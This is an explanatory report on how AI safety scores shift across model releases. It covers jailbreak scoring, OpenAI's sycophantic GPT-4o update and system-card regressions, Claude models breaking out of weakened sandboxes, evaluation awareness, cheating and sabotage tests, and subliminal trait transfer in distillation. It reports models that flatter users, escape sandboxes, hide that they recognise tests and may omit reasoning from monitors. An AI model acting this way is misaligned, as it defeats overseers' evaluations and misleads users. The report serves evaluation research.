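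### How a new scoring rule changed the Gemma results

The first version of Mitra's *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026) reported much higher attack success rates, including 45.5% for Gemma 2, 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4. It counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success, even if it was harmless. The second version, from November 2026, reports these figures as non-refusal rates.

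Prompts about copyright succeeded almost 100% of the time in every generation under the old rule, but succeed only 16% to 34% of the time under the new one. Mitra also withdrew the first version's p-values of about 0.03, which came from a programming error. The order of the four generations is the same under both rules.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found an average success rate of 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8% across eight attacks and three models, depending on which of three scoring procedures it used. The same model was the most vulnerable under all three procedures. In both studies, the ranking of models varied less than the success rates.

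The corrected rates still depend on a small judge model. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, reviewed 52 replies and confirmed 34 of the 46 that the small judge had labelled harmful. The two judges agreed 96% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal, but their kappa on harm was only 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa might have been higher with a more varied sample, because Mitra had picked replies with high scores and nearly all of them had the same label.

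The larger judge confirmed 18 of 21 harmful labels in cybercrime and 6 of 9 in misinformation, but only 5 of 10 in copyright, so the copyright results are much less trustworthy. Even if a third of Gemma 3's harmful labels in misinformation were wrong, its rate of harmful responses there would be about 53%, three times Gemma 2's.

### Old prompts on new models

Mitra also replayed each generation's adapted prompts on the other three, and between 1.4% and 7.9% of them drew a harmful reply. These percentages are shares of all the prompts kept for a generation, including the many that never worked on it, so they do not measure how many of the successful prompts also worked on another generation. Of the prompts adapted to Gemma 3, 33.7% worked on Gemma 3 and 2.4% worked on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of those that worked on Gemma 3 can also have worked on Gemma 4.

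The low rates could mislead a tester who checks a new version by replaying prompts that broke the old one. Prompts adapted to other generations drew harmful replies from Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, but prompts found by a new search on Gemma 3 did so 33.7% of the time. The tester would have missed that Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation so far.

Non-refusals carried over much more evenly. Gemma 3 engaged with 44% to 46% of the replayed prompts, whichever generation they came from, and Gemma 4 engaged with 14% to 18%. How readily a model engages seems to be a fairly general trait, while the prompts that elicit harmful responses from it are specific to that model.

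### How the three audits fit together

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must measure its quantity accurately. The paper illustrates a breach of the first condition with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

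Comparing the three audits' headline numbers directly would breach the first condition, because an 8-point change in multiple-choice scores, a 2-point change in over-refusal and a 15-point change in attack success concern different behaviours. The same model family could show all three changes.

Together, these findings suggest that a family can keep its general character while its individual scores and main type of harm change. Small Qwen models refused fewer harmless prompts than small Llama models across three generations, even though Llama's refusal rate on ToxiGen more than doubled and then halved. The four commercial families in the previous section also kept their order in English while their rates changed. A buyer can reasonably use past results to guess which of two families will refuse more, but needs to test the new version to learn its refusal rate or main type of harm.

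Even a family's general character can change between generations. Llama-3.3-70B lacked the caution of earlier Llama models, and Gemma's refusals of hard but harmless prompts tripled in one generation. Qwen may also have changed after the generations that Al Hasan and Biswas tested. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 81.3% of the time, and Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5%. Larsen used no harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether Qwen 3 also became more likely to refuse those.

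### Data that would settle the question

The balance between family and generation can be expressed as one number, the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between families / (variance between families + variance between generations of a family)

The closer it is to 1, the better a family's name predicts a new model's score, and near 0 the name is useless. The six ToxiGen over-refusal rates for Llama and Qwen give an estimate of about 0.6, but with only two families the 95% interval runs from 0 to almost 1. A useful estimate would need many more families, each with several generations of similar size. Each type of harm would also need its own estimate, because Gemma's results suggest that the value differs between cybercrime and misinformation.

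The models would have to answer every prompt several times. When Larsen ran each unchanged model under 20 combinations of randomness settings and seeds, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, it changed for 5% to 12%, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Repeated runs of the same version would show how much results vary without drift, which *The Moving Target* had to estimate by assuming that answers were independent. For searches like Mitra's, five runs per model would lower the smallest possible p-value from 0.10 to 0.008.

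To calculate the drift statistic D, researchers would also need to keep each answer. *The Moving Target* stored only totals for its published results, although its software now saves individual answers. Researchers would need to check the judges against human ratings on a random sample of replies from every generation, including replies labelled harmless.

Some tests don't need a judge. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 212 risky tasks and used automatic checks of files, logs and databases to establish whether the agents had caused harm. Each task has a harmless counterpart, which shows whether an agent that did no harm was able to do the work at all. Claude Opus 4.8, run in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, passed 92.0% of the harmless counterparts but caused harm in 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted towards its score. Without the harmless counterparts,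 an older generation could look safer than its successor only because it was less capable.

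## What OpenAI and Anthropic measured when one release replaced another

Developers are better placed than outside auditors to compare two versions of a model because they have both versions, can test them with the same prompts and grader, and can observe how each behaves with real users. OpenAI and Anthropic publish many of these comparisons in system cards, which are their reports on a model's tests and safeguards. But developers measure only the behaviours they think to test, and OpenAI had not tested for the main fault in an update it released in April 2025.

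### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI finished rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) that users complained it supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

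The fault came from the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores a model's replies and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

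OpenAI had tested the combined model before launch, with these results:

- Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good.
- The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, so they did not cover flattery.
- A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and seemed to like it.
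- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test was also a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on users' ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn good ratings. OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

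Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases and promised to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be small. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of people who used ChatGPT each week as 500 million.

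### Safe completions and the refusal rate

A few months later, OpenAI changed how its models handle risky requests. It had previously trained them to decide whether the safety policy allowed a request, and then either to help as fully as possible or to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that this approach works well when a user is openly malicious, but badly when the user's intent is unclear or when a topic is harmless in outline but dangerous in detail, as often happens in biology and computer security.

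Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The training process checks whether that answer breaks the safety policy, whatever the user may have intended.
3. Among answers that stay within the policy, it favours the most helpful one.

Suppose somebody asks how burglars open a certain kind of door lock. If a model is trained to refuse, its response depends on whether the user seems to be a burglar or a worried homeowner. A model trained on safe completions can explain to either of them that the lock is weak and which locks are better, without giving instructions for opening it.

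This makes the refusal rate a poor measure of safety. Suppose an old version refuses 60 of 100 such requests and gives unsafe answers to 10 of the others, while its successor refuses 5 and gives unsafe answers to 6. The successor is safer even though it refuses far less often. If it had given 15 unsafe answers, its refusal rate would still be 5%, but it would be less safe than the old version.

OpenAI reports that safe completions made GPT-5's reasoning model safer than its refusal-trained predecessor, o3, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The remaining failures were less severe, and the answers were much more helpful. In the Appen ratings described earlier, GPT-5 also gave fewer extremely harmful replies than GPT-4o.

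The main measure in OpenAI's cards is *not_unsafe*, the share of replies in which an AI grader finds no violation of the relevant policy. Like the Appen team's attack success rate, it treats a refusal the same as a useful safe answer, and a minor violation the same as a serious one.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

In ChatGPT, gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. It was the faster of the two main models that a router chose between. OpenAI tested GPT-4o and gpt-5-main on its Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations modelled on real use, and on several other tests. Bold marks every result that got worse.

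| Measure | GPT-4o → gpt-5-main |
|---|---|
| Illicit advice, non-violent | better, statistically significant |
| Illicit advice, violent | better, statistically significant |
| Threatening hate | **worse**, statistically significant |
| Sexual exploitation | **worse**, statistically significant |
| Non-violent hate | **worse**, not significant |
| Threatening harassment | **worse**, not significant |
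| Sexual content involving minors | **worse**, not significant |
| Jailbreaks: illicit advice | **0.937 → 0.934** |
| Jailbreaks: violence | **0.955 → 0.948** |
| Jailbreaks: abuse, disinformation, hate | **0.981 → 0.978** |
| Jailbreaks: sexual content | 0.961 → 0.967 |
| Obeying system instructions over users' | **worse** |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.145 → 0.052 |
| Invented answers to factual questions (lower is better) | 0.52 → 0.47 |

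The changes on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, are too small to matter much. OpenAI credits safe completions for the improvement on illicit advice. It played down the two significant regressions, saying that another of its models, o4-mini, scored about the same on threatening hate and that staff who read the sexually exploitative replies judged the violations to be of low severity. The comparison with o4-mini shows only that the new score was not unusual for an OpenAI model, and users of GPT-4o still got a replacement that did worse.

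Companies that build on the model may care more about the regression in obeying instructions. OpenAI trains its models to put the system's instructions above the user's. It tests this by having a malicious user try to extract a secret from the system prompt, or to make the model say "access granted" without meeting a secret condition. OpenAI said it would fix the regression.

Sycophancy improved the most. The offline sycophancy score fell by 64%, and in early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, but the drop in real traffic makes it less likely that the new model only learned to do well on tests of this kind.

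### Two versions of GPT-5 Instant

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, by then known as GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October 2025 to improve how it responds to people in distress. More than 170 mental health experts helped. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from 15 August.

| Test (higher is better unless noted) | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
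| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.906 | 0.959 |
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| Illicit advice, non-violent | 0.720 | 0.800 |
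| Illicit advice, violent | 0.782 | 0.834 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | **0.925** |
| Images: illicit advice | 0.990 | **0.986** |
| Images: attack planning | 1.000 | **0.995** |
| Factual questions: correct answers | 0.46 | **0.44** |
| Factual questions: invented answers (lower is better) | 0.49 | **0.52** |

All four jailbreak scores also improved, and the other four image categories improved or stayed the same. An August test of GPT-5 Instant's replies to a user with delusions would have been badly outdated by October, even though the product's name was the same.

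The largest gains are in the two categories that OpenAI was trying to improve. The clearest loss is outside them, on the factual test SimpleQA, where invented answers rose by three points. The test has about 4,000 short questions, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. The loss is small, but honesty about facts is also a safety behaviour.

### GPT-5.1 and its predecessors

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compared each of GPT-5.1's two versions, Instant and Thinking, with its predecessor.

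| Test | GPT-5 Instant (October) → GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5 Thinking → GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit advice, non-violent | 0.807 → 0.853 | **0.865 → 0.860** |
| Illicit advice, violent | 0.862 → 0.918 | **0.954 → 0.934** |
| Personal data | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.966 → 1.000 |
| Harassment | 0.745 → 0.836 | **0.815 → 0.747** |
| Hate | 0.806 → 0.897 | **0.883 → 0.839** |
| Extremism | 0.978 → 0.989 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
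| Violence | **0.953 → 0.938** | **0.946 → 0.930** |
| Sexual content | **0.951 → 0.917** | **0.906 → 0.895** |
| Sexual content involving minors | **0.961 → 0.957** | **0.953 → 0.901** |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.893 → 0.909 | **0.959 → 0.958** |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.943 → 0.950 | **0.979 → 0.950** |
| Mental health | **0.944 → 0.883** | 0.466 → 0.684 |
| Emotional reliance | **0.986 → 0.945** | **0.812 → 0.785** |
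| Jailbreaks | 0.850 → 0.976 | **0.974 → 0.967** |
| Images: hate | 0.990 → 0.993 | **0.984 → 0.980** |
| Images: illicit advice | **1.000 → 0.992** | **0.994 → 0.980** |
| Images: self-harm | **0.975 → 0.960** | **0.976 → 0.936** |

OpenAI describes both models as comparable in safety to their predecessors. That is fair for the Instant version, which improved in seven of the thirteen text categories and got worse in five. The Thinking version improved in two and got worse in ten. If each category that changed were equally likely to improve or get worse, independently of the others, at least ten of the twelve would get worse only about 2% of the time.

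Most of the falls are small, but they look larger as failure rates. The Thinking version's share of unsafe replies more than doubled for content involving minors (from 4.7% to 9.9%) and for self-harm instructions (from 2.1% to 5.0%). OpenAI says these rates do not represent average use, because it built the tests from hard cases.

Results from real traffic did not always match the benchmarks. On emotional reliance, the Thinking version did slightly worse in offline tests but better in early A/B tests, with high statistical confidence. OpenAI says its offline conversations are close to a worst case, since they are typically very long and contain bad replies from older models. A new version can therefore handle ordinary conversations better and extreme ones worse.

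Neither addendum includes a sycophancy score, even though OpenAI had to withdraw an update that spring because it was sycophantic. The GPT-5.1 addendum also leaves out the factual test on which the October version's score had fallen. Neither addendum gives an over-refusal rate, so readers can't tell how much of the gains came from the models refusing more often.

### The same two versions, scored twice

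The GPT-5.1 addendum also gives new scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant. These scores differ from the ones in OpenAI's comparison two weeks earlier, although neither version had changed.

| August → October version | Scores published in October | Scores published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | **0.933 → 0.925** | 0.922 → 0.978 |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.874 → 0.933 | 0.893 → 0.893 |
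| Emotional reliance | 0.507 → 0.976 | 0.688 → 0.986 |
| Images: illicit advice | **0.990 → 0.986** | 0.986 → 1.000 |
| Images: self-harm | 0.994 → 0.994 | **0.983 → 0.975** |
| Jailbreaks | 0.926–0.967 → 0.957–0.981 | 0.683 → 0.850 |

The extremism regression became an improvement, and a six-point gain on self-harm disappeared. Small samples probably explain some of this. OpenAI does not give the number of conversations, but 120 is the smallest number that could produce both of October's extremism scores. If there were 120, the older version would have failed 8 and the newer one 9, so the regression would be a difference of one conversation.

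The jailbreak scores differ much more, because the November test was an adaptation that was far harder for both versions. On that test, the share of unsafe replies fell from 15.0% for the October version to 2.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant. Comparing the October version's original scores (0.957 to 0.981) with GPT-5.1 Instant's 0.976 would wrongly suggest that resistance to jailbreaks had barely changed. Scores from two system cards are therefore comparable only if the developer has rerun the old model on the new test, as OpenAI did here.

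Developers have good reasons to change their tests. OpenAI's recent models scored almost perfectly on its older set of disallowed requests, so that set could no longer show whether a new version was better. But the replacements may favour newer models, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two versions each fail on 10% of all conversations, but on different ones. A test made only of the older version's failures would make the newer version look far safer, although the two are equally safe overall.

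This could have inflated the October update's gain on mental health, where the score rose from 0.273 to 0.926. It is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because OpenAI separately estimates that the update reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

### Mixed results across Claude releases

Anthropic's comparisons also show gains in some categories and losses in others. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, calls the model's results on the standard safety tests broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests. It did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. It also gave slightly fewer harmless replies to single harmful requests, and the decline was mainly in requests about illegal drugs. A company that relied on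 the overall description could miss a loss in a category that matters to its product.

Other updates changed both error rates. When Anthropic tested cyber-related requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Some changes affected neither rate. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 still had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among its recent models, but gave longer and more detailed answers than it should have in some harm-reduction conversations. The drift statistic D would not detect this kind of change.

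Anthropic sometimes corrected a regression outside the model. It found that Claude Mythos 5 rarely refused harmless requests but had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site. A business that uses the model through the API supplies its own system prompt, so it would not get that correction automatically. Anthropic confirmed that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than through the API without a system prompt.

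Honesty has also worsened at least once. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models because it more often complied with system prompts to assert claims it knew were false.

### A large improvement in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards around Fable. Before release, Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5, according to the Help Net Security article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

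The same article gives 3.3% for Opus 5.5, so Anthropic had already reached this level in another model two months earlier. But the improvement was not steady across every release and setting. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to dismiss as noise. It could mean that Mythos 5.2 is much better at staying within limits, or that it is better at detecting that a badly secured sandbox is probably a test.

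### Models that suspect a test

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the rate that a tester measures is a mixture:

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Here, a is the share of test runs that the model treats as tests, r₁ is how often it breaks the rules in those runs, and r₂ is how often it breaks them when it treats the situation as real.

Suppose two versions both break a rule 2% of the time when they suspect a test and 20% of the time when they don't. The older version suspects a test in 30% of runs, so its measured rate is 14.6%. The newer one suspects a test in 90% of runs, so its measured rate is 3.8%. The system card would show a reduction of almost three quarters, but users would see no difference.

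In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

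A model can consider this possibility and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure how often the suspicion affects what the model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links the suspicion to a specific choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the results from Anthropic's system card:

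| Model | Audit transcripts with a score of 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or by how much. In terms of the formula, Anthropic has an estimate of something like a, but readers also need r₁ and r₂.

These figures give some reason to doubt that suspicion alone explains the sandbox result. Opus 5.5 acted on its suspicions less often than Mythos 5.2 in the audit, yet the two did almost equally well in the sandbox. But the audit used different scenarios, and a weakened sandbox may look more like a test than most of those scenarios do.

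A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect. It placed two Fable models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat on a task. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Runs with cheating | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Relative fall |
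|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 57% | 34% | 40% |
| With the added line | 53% | 7% | 87% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 in both conditions, so some of the improvement does not depend on telling the models about a test. But the improvement looks more than twice as large when they are told. Telling Fable 5.1 hardly changed its behaviour, so a tester could safely have ignored this effect for that version and then been misled by ignoring it for Fable 5.2.

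The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial situation. peralice chose the added line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work, and calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and seemed to lie and overclaim about as often as Opus 5.5.

Testers can't rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But the model disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

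Post-training seems to be a major cause of models' awareness that they are being tested. The LessWrong post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that this awareness rose steadily while Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 with reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini voiced it more after further training. A model's tendency to recognise tests may therefore change with each release, since each gets new post-training. The post also reports that Anthropic accidentally trained Mythos and Opus 4.7 against their written reasoning, which may have taught them to leave out thoughts that would look bad to a monitor.

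AISI, an outside evaluator, tested whether four Claude models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advised caution in interpreting these results, partly because models had become more aware of evaluations. Opus 4.7's result could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of the test, or both.

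### The developers' case for their tests

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses several kinds of evidence to argue that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden faults. This evidence includes Anthropic's alignment tests, its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, and its experience with training processes that it designed adversarially. The report also argues that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave.

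The argument from earlier models depends on good behaviour tending to persist from one release to the next. Anthropic acknowledges that its case could fail if a model's tendencies change suddenly with scale, or if models are aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

Monitoring actual use partly addresses the second problem, since models have less reason to mistake real work for a test. For Mythos 5.1, the unwanted actions that Anthropic described occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model took them to finish a user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. OpenAI's A/B tests serve a similar purpose. Rare events are hard to measure with either method, and OpenAI notes that its early measurements for sensitive conversations have wide error bars for that reason. Neither method covers a large number of users until after a release.

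Readers of system cards can accept a developer's numbers and still disagree with its conclusion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment remains low, but complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic raises its estimates of biological risk from one model to the next without making clear what score would trigger stricter rules. Comparisons between models are easier to trust if the developer says in advance how large a regression would stop a release.

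Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends giving outside evaluators access to the internal workings of models that recognise tests. Evaluators could then use steering, as testers did with Mythos Preview, to adjust a model's internal states while it runs. They could suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested and estimate how often each version breaks the rules when it takes a situation to be real. If Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 still differed as much in the weakened sandbox with that suspicion suppressed, test recognition would be a much less likely explanation for the difference.

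## Small, distilled and fine-tuned models compared with their originals

In each comparison so far, a new release replaced an older model. Developers and their customers also make new models out of existing ones, usually to cut costs or to suit a particular job, and the result often keeps part of the original's name. Three methods are common:

- **Fine-tuning** continues a finished model's training on new examples. The new model starts with all of the original's refusals and can lose some of them.
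- **Distillation** trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student starts from its own weights, so it gains the teacher's refusals only if it learns them from those outputs.
- **Quantization** stores a model's weights with fewer bits. The new model keeps everything the original learned, but in a less precise form.

A cheaper model sold alongside a larger one may have been made by any of these methods, a mixture of them, or separate training on different data, and readers can rarely tell which from its name.

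### DeepSeek's distilled models and Qwen's chat models

A distilled model has two originals, the teacher and the student as it was before distillation, and testers need to distinguish between them. For example, DeepSeek-R1-7B, one of the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas audited, is a small Qwen model from Alibaba that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on outputs of R1, its own much larger reasoning model. The audit also includes a 32B version and Qwen chat models of both sizes.

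| | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, XSTest | Harmful compliance, ToxiGen | Over-refusal, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 12.44% | 0.22% | 0.26% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 15.69% | 6.44% | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.17% |

Judging by the margins of error, OR-Bench's toxic set has about 650 prompts, so DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers to roughly 195 of them and Qwen-2.5-7B to one.

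According to DeepSeek's model card, its distilled 7B model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen for mathematics, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas tested Alibaba's general chat model. The distilled model never went through that chat model's post-training, so distillation could not have removed any refusals that training had added.

The 32B pair is a better comparison because the two models share their pre-training. According to the same model card, DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-32B, the pre-trained model that Alibaba also used to make its chat version. After different further training, one model gave harmful answers to 15.69% of the toxic prompts and the other gave none. A buyer can therefore infer very little about what a model refuses from the fact that it is "based on Qwen".

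Neither pair shows whether R1's safety behaviour carried over to its students, because the audit did not include R1. A tester would have to send the same prompts to the teacher, the starting model and the student to find out what distillation preserved. The 7B student complied with 30% of the toxic prompts. If R1 did too, the student would be about as cautious as its teacher, but if R1 complied with only 2%, the student would have learned R1's style of reasoning without its caution.

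The size of the gap depends on the prompts. On ToxiGen's hate speech, all four models gave harmful answers less than 0.3% of the time, so that benchmark alone would show almost no difference. The label "harmful" also covers fairly mild cases. In one XSTest example, a user asks why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them, and DeepSeek-R1-7B replies with an organised list of reasons. The study's two judges often disagreed about cases like this, which makes the exact rates uncertain, but the choice of judge is unlikely to explain a difference of 195 prompts to one.

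Size may matter too, since the 32B distilled model did about twice as well as the 7B one on OR-Bench, but the two also started from different kinds of Qwen model. Among Alibaba's own chat models, the small one was nearly as safe as the large ones on this test, so smaller models are not necessarily less safe.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer who worries about distillation can read the teacher's outputs and remove anything harmful before training the student. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student can pick up a teacher's trait even from data that has nothing to do with it. The basic experiment has four steps:

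1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt such as "You love owls."
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything but numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never gets the system prompt.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names owls. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the original experiments the preference for owls did not pass between different base models, for instance from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

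Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both findings in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured how the owl prompt, or one for another animal, shifts the teacher's activations, the internal values that a model computes while it processes text. Adding the average shift, called a steering vector, to the activations of a model with no such prompt makes that model favour the animal too. The same shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. When a student learns to imitate those numbers, its activations shift in nearly the same direction, so it acquires the preference as a side effect.

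Two interventions support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When they undid the student's shift along its own learned direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the numbers have little effect on a student from another base model. Vectors from OLMo, an open model, made Qwen's number lists harder for OLMo to predict. Between two OLMo models of the same size with different post-training, the vectors made the lists easier to predict.

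This suggests that a hidden trait is more likely to pass to a new version that a developer trains from the same base, using outputs of the previous version. A smaller model in the same family should pick up little in this way, because its weights differ from the flagship model's.

#### How easily the effect appears

Later studies disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. They argue that it depends on LoRA, a particular fine-tuning method.

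That method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is a matrix of original weights, and B and A are two thin matrices whose product is the correction. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and α sets its strength. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,000.

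In Nief and colleagues' tests, transfer was strongest at middling adapter ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that transfer is strongest at middling ranks. Lower ranks need a higher learning rate (larger training steps), and when the researchers tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

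The two groups agree that full fine-tuning passes on little at this scale. They disagree about whether LoRA itself causes the transfer, which matters to anyone hoping to prevent it by avoiding LoRA. Feng and colleagues think the cause is *regularization*, any constraint that favours small or simple changes to a model. In their experiments, a rank-256 adapter trained on 10,000 lists barely acquired the trait. With a penalty on large weights, it acquired the trait about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 adapter, or more strongly. Adding distinct examples also strengthened transfer, but repeating the same ones did not.

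On this evidence, full fine-tuning can also transfer the trait, but it needs orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter. The 3% figure is only weakly reassuring, because a developer may well distil from far more than 25,800 examples. The 87% is close to a worst case, because Feng and colleagues report each set-up at the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer.

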